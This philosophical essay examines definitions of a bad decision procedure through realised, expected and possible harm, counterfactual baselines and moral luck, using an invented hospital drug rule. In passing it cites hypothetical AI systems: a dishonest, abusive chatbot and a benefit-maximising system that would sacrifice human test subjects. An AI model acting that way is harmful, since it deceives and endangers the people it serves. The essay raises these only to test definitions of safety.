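# Moral Luck, Counterfactual Harm and the Definition of a Bad Decision Procedure

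## Harm as the test of a bad decision procedure

A decision procedure is a rule, habit or program that yields a choice for each situation it faces. Examples include a bank's lending formula, a driver's habit of braking at an amber light and a hospital's rule for prescribing. The situation consists of the facts at the time of the choice, including those the procedure does not detect. A patient's rare allergy that nobody has looked for is part of the situation, even though it has no influence on the prescription. A natural way to define a bad procedure is as one that causes harm.

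The explanation runs into trouble with a procedure that has hurt nobody so far but would hurt someone in a situation where it has not yet been used. Two people can agree on every fact about such a procedure and still disagree about whether it is bad. Some of that disagreement is only verbal, and a few definitions will resolve it. The rest is harder to resolve, and moral philosophers have debated a similar question about people under the name of moral luck.

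Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, defended the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Critics had complained that nobody could apply the theory to concrete cases without practical difficulty or paradox. Bales replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The same distinction applies to procedures themselves. Harm may be what makes a procedure bad even if nobody can tell which procedures are bad before the harm occurs. That would make harm a poor guide to choosing procedures, but it wouldn't show that harm is the wrong way to define a bad one.

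### Three definitions

A person is harmed if they are worse off than a baseline, and the size of the gap is the counterfactual harm. The baseline may be how well off they would have been under another action or policy, or it may be a set level of welfare. Any definition of a bad decision procedure in terms of harm needs a baseline, though choosing one is hard.

The simplest definition is the realised-harm definition, under which a procedure is bad if it has actually caused harm. Applying it requires only a record of what happened when the procedure was used, not probabilities or a list of imaginable situations. A procedure that nobody has ever used cannot be bad under this definition. The verdict can also change over time, because a procedure that has been harmless so far becomes bad once it causes harm, even if nobody has changed it.

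On the expected-harm definition, a procedure is bad if its average harm over a stated distribution of situations is too high. The distribution consists of the situations that count and the weight given to each. If p(s) is the weight of situation s, and h(s) is the harm the procedure's choice causes in that situation, the average is the sum of p(s) × h(s) over all the situations. The definition does not specify the weights or the threshold above which an average is too high.

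Under the possible-harm definition, a procedure is bad if it would cause harm in at least one situation within a stated range. An engineer applies the same kind of test when checking whether any permitted load would make a bridge collapse. Probability plays no part in this definition, so a situation that arises once in a thousand cases counts as much as one that arises once in a billion. Whether a procedure counts as bad therefore depends almost entirely on which situations the range includes.

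The distinction between realised and expected harm resembles one within consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, distinguishes actual-consequence consequentialism, in which rightness depends on what an act in fact brings about, from expected-value consequentialism, in which it depends on the average value of the act's possible consequences, weighted by probability.

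### A hospital’s rule

In an invented case, a hospital's rule is to give drug D to every patient with a certain infection. Without treatment, 60% of these patients die. The hospital could instead give a standard drug, and none would die. None die on D either, except among patients with an enzyme deficiency that the hospital does not detect. One patient in 1,000 has the deficiency, and half of those who have it die if they take D.

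For a patient picked at random, the risk of dying on D is therefore 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one death in 2,000 patients on average. Suppose the hospital has treated 500 patients who arrived independently of one another. The chance that none of them was deficient is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The chance that none of them died is 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.78, which is higher because a deficient patient may survive.

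If 100 hospitals adopted the rule in identical wording and treated 500 patients each, about 61 of them, on average, would never see a deficient patient. About 17 would treat at least one and lose none, and about 22 would have at least one death.

If two hospitals use the same rule, only deaths count as harm, and only one of the hospitals has had a death, then on the realised-harm definition the rule is bad at that hospital but not at the other. A defender of the definition can consistently reply that each verdict concerns the rule as that hospital has used it, and the two histories differ. But the definition then gives no guidance to a third hospital deciding whether to adopt the rule, because that hospital has no history of using it.

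Under the expected-harm definition, the relevant figure is 0.0005 more deaths per patient than on the standard drug, or a quarter of a death over 500 patients. The rule is bad if the highest acceptable excess is below one death per 2,000 patients. The case as described gives no reason to prefer D to the standard drug, so it is hard to see why the hospital should accept any excess, and on that reasoning the rule is bad from the start. The choice of baseline matters, because the same rule looks excellent compared with no treatment, under which about 300 of the 500 patients would have died. The first death may change what the doctors believe about the average excess, but not the average itself.

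The possible-harm definition also classifies the rule as bad before anyone dies, provided that the stated range includes people with the deficiency. Most of the argument will be about that condition. If the range includes only patients the hospital has actually treated, the definition gives the same answers as the realised-harm definition except when a deficient patient took D and survived. The rule "give the standard drug" is also bad if the range is widened to include someone with a fatal allergy to that drug.

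### Working definitions that mix harm and danger

People who need a definition of safety tend not to choose among these three. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D’Alessandro (2024) asks whether AI systems that follow moral rules would also be safe. He defines a safe system as one whose decisions do not unduly “harm or endanger” humans.

A system harms someone only if that person ends up worse off, but it can endanger people who end up unhurt. The hospital's rule harms half of the deficient patients who take D and endangers all of them. It is less clear whether the rule endangers the other 999 patients in every 1,000. Given everything that is true of their bodies, they were never at risk from D, but given what the doctors know, each of them ran a risk of one in 2,000. Using the word "endanger" therefore involves choosing whether danger depends on the facts or on the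 evidence.

D'Alessandro stresses the word "unduly", and his reasons count against the widest form of the possible-harm definition. He thinks a safe system should not be required to avoid harming anyone under any circumstances. Every action has effects that spread through the future, and some of them will involve "harms in expectation", so a strict ban might leave the system unable to do anything. He would also still call a system safe if it scrupulously took the mildest option when forced to choose between harmful ones, or if it slightly inconvenienced someone in the course of harmless work. He leaves open what makes harm undue. His own argument concerns only extreme harms such as human extinction, and he says that a system "nontrivially likely" to cause them is unsafe on anyone's view.

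That last test is a fourth definition, which sets a threshold on the probability of harm, whereas the expected-harm definition sets one on the average amount. The difference hardly matters for catastrophes, because a real chance of extinction is too much by either measure, and nobody proposes waiting for a record of outcomes before judging the procedure. It matters for the hospital, where the harm is one death and its probability is small.

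D'Alessandro judges safety over different ranges of situations in two of his examples. In one, a dishonest and abusive chatbot can talk only to a few researchers, who know better than to mind its insults. He counts its behaviour as safe, and it is safe because these are its only users. In the other, a system that maximises expected benefit identifies an opportunity to do so by sacrificing many human test subjects. He describes this system as prone to unsafe behaviour, which concerns what it would do given the chance. Both judgments are reasonable, but the chatbot might also fail if it were judged by what it would do with other users.

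Official definitions also mix actual and potential harm, though some separate the two. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments concerned with risk and harm, which often define an incident by potential harm, actual harm or both. The paper defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury to a person's health, and an AI hazard as one in which the system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. It counts near misses as hazards. If the hospital's rule were an AI system, a death it led to would be an incident, and a deficient patient's survival after receiving D would be a near miss and therefore a hazard. "Plausibly" requires more than bare possibility but doesn't specify a probability, so whoever applies the definition must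 decide how likely an incident has to be.

The European Union's AI Act uses both the likelihood of harm and actual harm in its definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, much like an expected-harm calculation. A serious incident, by contrast, requires that the system has led to a death, serious damage or another listed harm. The definition of a "widespread infringement" includes both actual and likely harm, covering an unlawful act that "has harmed or is likely to harm" people's collective interests.

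The US standards agency NIST takes its definition of safety from an international technical standard. According to its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), AI systems should not, “under defined conditions”, lead to a state in which life, health, property or the environment is in danger. This is close to the possible-harm definition, with the defined conditions as the stated range, but it forbids a state of danger rather than harm itself. NIST treats conduct in unexpected settings separately, as a matter of robustness. If the hospital’s defined conditions covered only patients with normal enzymes, its rule would be safe in this sense but not robust. *Mitigating AI Risk*, guidance from the US Department of Homeland Security for operators of critical infrastructure, starts from the NIST definition and widens it so that safety means reducing “the probability of expected harms and the possibility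 of unexpected harms”.

### Two counterfactuals

Much of the confusion arises because the sentence "this rule would cause harm" contains two easily missed claims about things that did not happen.

Suppose a woman with the deficiency has taken D and died. The claim that the rule harmed her means that she would have lived on the standard drug. This comparison keeps the actual patient and her situation fixed and changes only the choice of drug. Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in *Counterfactual harm* that a definition of harm needs such comparisons, because any definition based only on what actually happened will fail to identify the harmful action in some cases.

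Suppose that no deficient patient has ever come. When we say that the rule would give D to such a patient, we hold the rule fixed and vary the situation. This kind of claim also needs a different kind of evidence. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an online encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, compares early tests of an AI system to draws from a barrel. Draws from Barrel A can support statistical guarantees about later draws from Barrel A if all the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. We can infer something about Barrel B from them only to the extent that the two barrels are alike.

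Either claim can be uncertain when the other is not. With a written rule such as "give D", anyone can say what treatment a patient would get, so the only uncertainty is whether that patient would have done better on something else. With an opaque program, trials may have established how each drug affects different patients, while nobody can say which drug the program would pick for an unusual patient.

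The comparison between treatments can also fall within the supposition about the patient. The hospital's rule is said to be possibly harmful because, if a deficient patient came, she would get D and might die of it when the standard drug would have saved her. The realised-harm definition drops the supposition but keeps the comparison, since calling an outcome a harm implies that the patient would have done better otherwise. So a person who distrusts all claims about what would have happened cannot avoid them by appealing to realised harm.

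### Moral luck

On the realised-harm definition, about 22 of the 100 hospitals have a bad rule and the rest do not, though nothing that anyone at those hospitals did accounts for the difference. Our judgements of people can vary with luck in a similar way, which Bernard Williams called "moral luck". *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) traces the contemporary discussion to a 1976 symposium between Williams and Thomas Nagel. Williams's best-known case is a version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art without knowing whether he has the talent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams held that only success could justify the choice. Nagel's reply, also titled *Moral Luck*, sorted the kinds of luck and set out the difficulty in the form that most later writers have used.

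The difficulty starts from the Control Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states that people are open to moral judgment only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors they control. It follows that we ought not to judge two people differently if they differ only through factors beyond their control. Moral luck occurs when we correctly judge someone morally even though a significant part of what we judge them for was outside their control. Nagel's wording is a little looser because it requires only that we go on treating the person as an object of moral judgment, whether or not we are right to.

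Three kinds of luck matter for decision procedures:

- Resultant luck is luck in how a choice turns out once someone has made it. A deficient patient takes D, and lives or dies.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in which situations an agent faces. A deficient patient comes to one hospital and none comes to another.
- Constitutive luck is luck in the traits and dispositions an agent has, such as a doctor’s careless temperament.

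Nagel also lists causal luck, which is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. It amounts to the problem of free will. Some philosophers think circumstantial and constitutive luck already cover it.

Whether luck is resultant or circumstantial depends on which choice is being judged. For a doctor prescribing D to one patient after another, the arrival of a deficient patient is a circumstance. But for the committee that adopted the rule years ago, every later arrival is part of how its decision turned out. Nagel's example of a driver who has neglected his brakes is like the committee's case. Although the luck lies in whether a child runs into the road, Nagel classes it as luck in results.

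The Control Principle applies to moral judgments of people. Nagel distinguishes judging a person to be bad from judging a thing or state of affairs to be bad, and he says that a lack of control undermines only the first. Since nobody blames a prescribing rule, the principle gives no direct reason against calling the hospital's rule bad because of deaths that depended on who happened to fall ill. It does give a reason to be cautious about blaming the doctors who wrote the rule.

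## What the outcome is compared with

How many of the deaths on D count as harms depends on the baseline. Some of the patients who died would also have died without treatment, but all of them would have lived on the standard drug.

### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers usually begin with the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna puts it in *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for someone if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one where the event doesn't happen and as little else as possible is different. "Overall" means that good and bad effects are added together, so an operation that causes a week of pain but prevents a year of it is not harmful overall.

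The account also gives the size of a harm, which is greater the better off the person would otherwise have been. Pitcovski (2022), in *Explaining Harm*, credits it with making sense of the harm of death, which may involve no suffering but deprives someone of the life they would have had. He still thinks it fails, because some bad states that depend on an event don't make the event more harmful, and he proposes an account based on what the event explains. Counterfactuals are hard to avoid here, though. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson reply in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm* (2024) that he must say whether an event can explain the absence of a state only if that state would otherwise have obtained, and that either answer causes trouble.

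The phrase "the closest possible world" is awkward to apply to a decision procedure. If the hospital had not given D to a certain patient, it might have given the standard drug or nothing, depending on its habits and what it had in stock. It would be strange if the harmfulness of D depended on what the hospital had in stock.

### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues avoid this by stating the alternative outright. They call it the default action, and it can be a whole policy. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows. Let ā be the default action and let U, the utility, be a number for how well off the person is. The harm is then:

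h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. The difference in utility at the end is the shortfall, or how much better off the patient would have been under the default. Taking the maximum of zero and the shortfall discards the cases where the patient would have been worse off, which go into a matching formula for benefit. P is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given everything observed, including how the patient actually fared. Calculating P requires a causal model, a set of equations that specifies what would happen to each kind of patient under each action. The expected harm of an action, before anyone takes it, is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

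The main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in all. Treatment 2 cures 80%, so the recovery rate is the same, but it kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Let survival count as 1 and death as 0, and let the default be no treatment. Nobody dies on treatment 1 who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is zero. In the model, the allergy to treatment 2 is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated. A patient who dies on treatment 2 therefore had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so the harm in that case is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

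By their Theorem 1, an action's expected utility minus the default's equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, which matches the gap between the 80% recovery rate under either treatment and the 50% rate under the default. The theorem holds because the gain minus the loss in each possible case equals the difference in utility, and averaging preserves this.

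Anyone who looks only at average outcomes will therefore be indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm, so that an agent accepts one more unit of harm only in return for 1 + λ units of benefit. They also prove that objectives which ignore counterfactuals can go wrong when the environment changes. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, they found that a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect cut expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. The size of that reduction in harm depends on the model, though, because researchers can't observe the same patient on two doses at once.

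The theorem also shows that the expected-harm definition is ambiguous. "Average harm" could mean the losses alone, which come to 0.1 for treatment 2, or the losses minus the gains, which come to −0.3 for both treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, since expanded) describes a similar dispute among statisticians about medicine. Dawid and Senn defend treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, whereas Mueller and Pearl want the probability of harming a patient to count for more than the probability of benefiting one.

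A patient who doesn't know whether she is allergic has an 80% chance of survival on either treatment, so she seems to have no reason to prefer treatment 1 for her own sake. Her doctor might prefer it, because some patients on treatment 2 die of what the doctor gave them. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but cite no evidence. Treatment 1 also ranks higher under a definition that counts only losses.

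### One rule and five baselines

In the hospital example, half of the deficient patients die on D. The table compares this result with five baselines, again counting survival as 1 and death as 0.

| Baseline | Deaths among deficient patients under the baseline | Expected harm of D to a deficient patient |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 60% | 0.2, if the two risks are independent |
| Previous practice, if the hospital already used D | 50% | 0 |
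| Standard policy, if it is the standard drug | 0% | 0.5 |
| Best available choice, here the standard drug | 0% | 0.5 |
| A fixed level of welfare, here survival | Not needed | 0.5 |

**No treatment.** D helps deficient patients on average, lowering their deaths from 60% to 50%, but it still harms some of them. If the risk of dying on D is independent of the risk of dying untreated, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of deficient patients die on D and would have lived untreated. Another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 live because of D, so the net gain is 0.1, as Theorem 1 requires. Richens and colleagues note that clinical trials commonly make this independence assumption.

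The two death rates alone don't determine how much harm D does compared with no treatment. If D fails to work in some deficient patients, everyone who dies on it might have died untreated, in which case the harm is zero. If D poisons people who would have recovered, the harm could be as high as 0.4, since only 40% would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues give a general upper bound of this kind for when the causal model is unknown. When D is compared with the standard drug, the death rates are enough, because nobody dies on the standard drug and so every death on D is a harm.

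Comparing a drug with no treatment makes sense when the question is what the drug itself does to people. It is less suitable for judging a hospital, because a hospital that treated nobody would score zero harm while 60% of its patients died. Beckers and colleagues make this objection to Richens and colleagues, and add that no treatment would then be preferable to treatment 2. That is true for someone who only minimises harm. On the penalised measure, however, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment is better only if λ is above 3. The objection is therefore much stronger against a definition that counts a procedure as bad if it does any harm than against the decision rule that Richens and colleagues propose.

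**Previous practice.** People often compare a change with what it replaced. Richens and colleagues do this in an example where Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The default is to leave it alone. One option is a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does, so it cannot harm her. An assistant that only penalizes variable returns never picks this trade. It would reduce or cancel her investment instead, because it treats losses it causes the same as losses the market would have caused anyway.

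This baseline is weak when the default is an established bad practice. The default action always has zero harm because it is compared with itself. If the hospital has given D for years, giving D again counts as harmless, even though the deficient patients keep dying.

**A standard policy.** Richens and colleagues suggest using clinical guidelines, a more demanding baseline, for cases of negligence. D's expected harm for deficient patients is 0.5 if the guideline recommends the standard drug and zero if it recommends D.

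Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's 2024 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* makes this point with a case very similar to the hospital's. A doctor prescribes a standard and reliable medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but did no harm according to a measure whose default is the standard medicine. Richens and colleagues had discussed a similar case and argued that someone who asks whether the medicine harmed the patient wants to compare it with no treatment, so the default should be no treatment. Beckers and colleagues respond that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one.

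Someone describing what happened to a patient can compare it with several alternatives, and all of those comparisons can be true. But a definition of a bad procedure is used to decide whether a particular procedure is bad, and if the person applying it may choose any default for the comparison, they can get whichever answer they want.

**The best available choice.** On this comparison, a treatment harms a patient whenever another option would have left them better off. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives, and so reach different figures from Richens and colleagues for the two-treatment example. They find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% of those who take it die and 80% of those who die would have survived on treatment 2. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including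 those the disease would otherwise have killed.

Richens and colleagues object that if treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, doctors would normally call it less effective for them, not harmful. The baseline also relies on hindsight, since nobody in the example can tell in advance which patients are resistant to one treatment or allergic to the other. The hospital can't use such ignorance as a defence, because it can save every deficient patient without identifying them, by giving everyone the standard drug.

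**A fixed level of welfare.** Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default utility instead of the result of a default action. An event harms someone only if they end up below that level and they got this outcome instead of a better one because the event happened instead of some alternative. The second condition matters when no available action would reach the default level. Suppose the customary tip on Alice's bill is $20 but she has only $5. Giving the waiter all $5 does not harm him, but giving him $1 harms him by $4.

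The default level may vary with the context, and changing it can change which option is least harmful. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a medicine keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would restore full health, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of only p. If the patient has got used to life on the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5p.

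Richens and colleagues object more generally to fixed levels. Someone who steals half of a lottery winner's money harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. Beckers and colleagues can set the default at the full winnings, but that level then serves the same purpose as a comparison with what would have happened without the theft.

### When something just as bad would have happened

Suppose that if the hospital had not adopted D, a regional purchasing office would have made it use drug F, which kills exactly the same deficient patients. The patients who died on D would then have died on F, so the simple comparative account implies that the rule harmed none of them, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before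 he is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him anyway.

Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by restricting which effects of an action count. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. To find the direct harm, they remove Alice's theft but keep Eve's actual behaviour. Eve didn't steal the clubs, so Bob would still have them and Alice has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get the same answer from a definition of causation by their co-author Joseph Halpern. Under this definition, we check whether the outcome would have been different without the event, but we may hold some facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives. Both methods also count the deaths on D as harms, because F was never used.

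The two groups disagree about how much freedom such methods should allow. Beckers and colleagues complain that Richens and colleagues have no systematic way of choosing which effects to leave out, so a modeller can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that Halpern's definition finds harms that aren't there. In one example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives. By this test the officer harmed him, although he was going to die either way. Beckers and colleagues accept that such cases are a difficulty for theories of causation, but set it aside as not specific to harm. They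 are right that it isn't specific to harm, but a definition of harm that rests on causation has the same difficulty.

Philosophers have also tried revising the comparative account. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a variant meant to solve preemption. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* argues that the mistake is to evaluate every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation. Work from 2026 focuses less on individual cases where the account gives an awkward verdict. *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) argues that philosophers have overlooked the real significance of preemption and overdetermination for an account that relies so heavily on counterfactual dependence. Adam Wingårdh, whose *Synthese* paper is the subject of LSE's *The real problem with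 counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), considers counterfactual accounts dominant and thinks objections from special cases have limited force against them.

Someone judging a procedure can avoid much of the problem by naming the alternative. If the question is how D compares with the standard drug, it doesn't matter that the purchasing office would have imposed F. A campaigner deciding whether to get D withdrawn does have to consider this, because withdrawing D would save nobody if F replaced it. So D can be a bad rule even if withdrawing it would achieve nothing.

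### Harming and failing to help

The comparative account also seems to count too many harms. If Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, Bob is worse off than he would have been if she had given them to him, yet few people would say she has harmed him. This is called the omission problem. In *Harm*, de Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that it has the same source as the preemption problem and that Hanna's attempt to defend the account against both fails.

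Both groups solve the simple case by choosing a suitable baseline. Richens and colleagues take the default to be that Alice keeps her clubs, so keeping them does no harm. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over. For Beckers and colleagues, Bob's default level of welfare is the level he has without the clubs. They compare this with not tipping a waiter, which harms him in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

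They disagree when the omission has further consequences. Suppose Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a golf club. Richens and colleagues say that Alice still only failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues say that she harmed him by keeping the clubs, because being robbed left him below his default level. They regard a judgment of harm as morally neutral, since even forest fires cause harm, so they don't mean that she deserves blame. Their positions are reversed if Alice steals money from Bob and Eve quietly replaces it. Richens and colleagues count the theft as a harm, but Beckers and colleagues do not, because Bob ends up no worse off than his default.

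The dispute matters for procedures because "do nothing" is often one of their outputs. If the baseline is doing nothing, a triage rule that wrongly sends patients home can never harm them. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by letting the default depend on the person's role. The default is the treatment that guidelines require when a doctor neglects a patient, and no treatment when the person is a passing stranger. This seems right, but it means that choosing the baseline requires knowing what the hospital owes its patients as well as the causes and effects.

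### Single choices and whole procedures

The comparisons so far have mostly been between two ways of treating one patient, but a whole procedure can also be compared with another. When the procedure doesn't affect which situations arise, its average harm is still the weighted sum over situations, with each choice compared with the one the other procedure would have made. For the hospital's rule, the average harm per patient is 0.0005 compared with the standard drug and 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 compared with no treatment, because D harms nobody with normal enzymes.

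The sum no longer works if the procedure changes the situations in which it is used. A rule of prescribing antibiotics for every sore throat may breed resistant bacteria. No single prescription makes a noticeable difference, so we would find almost no harm if we changed one prescription at a time and otherwise kept to the rule. We could find a large harm if we compared the whole rule with one that prescribes fewer antibiotics.

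A procedure can also limit the options available for each choice. In an example by Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is longer than the time left, so the software can only carry on or swerve into a safety fence. It swerves, and Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. Compared with carrying on, swerving was a good choice. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered round the obstacle unhurt. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about which options belong in the model. It is also a disagreement about what is being judged, since the manufacturer defends the car's choice while Bob objects to the design that left out the alert.

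The authors also describe a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than people do but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the outcome with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that the software is the best policy overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. The family may be right that the patient was harmed, even if the hospital is right that it has the better procedure. But the hospital restricts the comparison too much, because if only outcomes under the existing policy count, no patient's death can be evidence for switching to another policy.

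### What a decent procedure would do

Comparing the rule with what a decent procedure would have done makes the definition circular, although it fits the way people talk about negligence and would avoid a choice among all these baselines. A procedure is bad if it causes harm, it causes harm if people end up worse off than they would have been under a decent procedure, and a decent procedure is presumably one that isn't bad. Someone who doesn't already know whether D is a bad rule can't use this definition to find out.

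Defining "decent" independently of harm can break the circle. A decent procedure could be one that follows the current guidelines, though these may recommend D. It could instead be the one that produces the highest average welfare of any procedure the hospital could have used. This definition doesn't refer to harm, and it selects the standard drug. But every procedure except the best would then do some harm on average, so the definition must allow some shortfall from the highest average and specify which procedures the hospital could really have used.

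"Decent" could also mean giving people what they are owed. Both groups come close to this. Richens and colleagues insist that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable action, but in the golf-club case they choose it by asking whether Alice has an obligation. Beckers and colleagues want harm to be morally neutral, but they set the default level by asking whether the recipient is entitled to expect the clubs. This reading removes the circularity, as long as we can work out what people are owed without first knowing which procedures are bad. A bad procedure is then one that leaves people worse off than they had a right to be, and much of the definition's content comes from a theory of rights.

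### Doing without the concept

Bradley thinks the concept of harm itself is the problem. According to de Villiers-Botha, he considers the comparative account the most plausible one, but thinks the problems of omission and preemption are fatal to it. In a 2012 passage quoted by Beckers and colleagues, he calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing it with "more well-behaved notions". Beckers and colleagues disagree because they think that better tools for describing causation, together with an explicit default, can handle the cases that earlier accounts could not.

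Following Bradley's advice would hinder the judging of procedures less than one might expect. The hospital could report that the death rate among deficient patients is 50 percentage points higher on D than on the standard drug, and 10 points lower than with no treatment. It could add that, if the risks are independent, one in five deficient patients dies on D but would have lived untreated. These statements are consistent, and nobody has to decide which of them measures the harm. Anyone who wants to call the rule bad would then have to say which alternative it is worse than, and by how much.

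The drawback is greater for people who think that harming someone is worse than failing to help them, as the medical maxim "first, do no harm" suggests. They need to know which shortfalls are harms so that they can give those extra weight. On their view, a hospital that gives D to a deficient patient may be doing something worse than one that leaves her untreated, even though her chance of survival is ten percentage points higher with D.

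## When the same choice turns out differently

Suppose two hospitals follow the rule of giving D, and each treats one patient with the enzyme deficiency. The patients are alike in every respect when they take the drug, but one dies and the other survives because of something that happens later, such as a nurse happening to reach the survivor sooner. The hospitals made the same choice in the same situation, so the luck is resultant. If a hidden gene had determined who died, the hospitals would have faced different situations and the luck would have been circumstantial.

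The realised-harm definition again makes the rule bad only at the hospital where the patient died. The expected-harm definition gives the same verdict for both hospitals, since each gave D to someone with a 50% chance of dying on it. Of 100 such pairs of hospitals, about 50 would have one death and one survival, 25 would have two deaths and 25 would have none.

Someone can judge the two rules differently without saying that the doctors at one hospital deserve more blame. But many of the arguments about whether a bad result makes a person more blameworthy apply to any verdict on a choice.

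### Drivers and gunmen

In Nagel's example, two people drive equally recklessly and one of them kills a pedestrian who happens to be in the way. Most of us blame that driver more, but most of us also accept the Control Principle, which implies that the two drivers are equally blameworthy. Hartman's *Accepting Moral Luck* treats this as a contradiction within common sense.

The same thing happens with intended harm. Two would-be murderers have the same plan and aim, but one victim trips just as the bullet arrives and survives. We tend to blame the successful murderer more, although neither gunman controlled whether the victim tripped. We react differently when nobody is at fault. If two drivers take every precaution and one kills a dog that runs in front of the car, we are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other.

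If nobody could have known about the deficiency, the doctors at the hospitals are like the careful drivers, and the death gives us no reason to blame anyone. If the medical journals had been full of warnings, the doctors are more like the reckless drivers. Michael Otsuka's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, builds on this difference. He thinks people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame, but that once they take a risk they should have declined, a bad result can increase their blame. On his view, the death could count against doctors who ignored the warnings, but not against doctors who had none.

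The realised-harm definition makes no such distinction. Under it, the rule is bad at the hospital where the death occurred, whether or not anyone there could have foreseen it. Otsuka's view therefore can't support the definition as it stands, even though he thinks results matter.

### Responsible for more, or more responsible

Michael Zimmerman tries to resolve the contradiction by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. Scope is what a person is responsible for, and degree is how blameworthy the person is. The successful murderer is responsible for a death and the unsuccessful one is not, so their responsibility differs in scope. Zimmerman says that they are still equally blameworthy, and that the Control Principle applies only to degree.

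This explains why it seems wrong to say that the two gunmen have done the same thing. One of them has killed somebody, so they have done different things. It also suggests how to describe the hospitals. Only one is responsible for a death, but it doesn't follow that it was following a worse rule.

The distinction doesn't settle whether being responsible for more can make someone more blameworthy. It often seems to, since a thief who steals two wallets is usually more blameworthy than a thief who steals one. Zimmerman can reply that the second theft involves a second choice, whereas the gunman whose bullet hits makes no more choices than the one whose bullet misses. That is a good reply for anyone who already thinks that only choices affect the degree of blame, but someone who thinks that deaths affect it too will regard it as a restatement of Zimmerman's view.

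Hartman accepts much of the same picture but reaches the opposite conclusion. Following John Greco, he distinguishes a person's moral record, which covers the traits, actions and consequences they are praiseworthy or blameworthy for, from their moral worth, which is how good or bad a person they are. The reckless driver who kills has a worse record than the one who doesn't, but is no worse a person. Hartman thinks we mistakenly infer "no more blameworthy" from "no worse a person". He and Zimmerman agree that only one driver has killed, and they could agree that neither is the worse person. They disagree about whether the death adds to the blame the driver deserves, and neither distinction can settle that by itself.

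### A death as evidence

Norvin Richards, Judith Jarvis Thomson and others explain our reactions differently. We seldom know how careful somebody was, or how committed a gunman was to killing, and results give us some evidence. Someone who succeeds in murdering has probably made a serious plan and carried it out, but someone who fails may have been half-hearted. We judge the two differently because we know different things about them. On this view, we would stop treating them differently if we knew that their intentions and efforts were the same.

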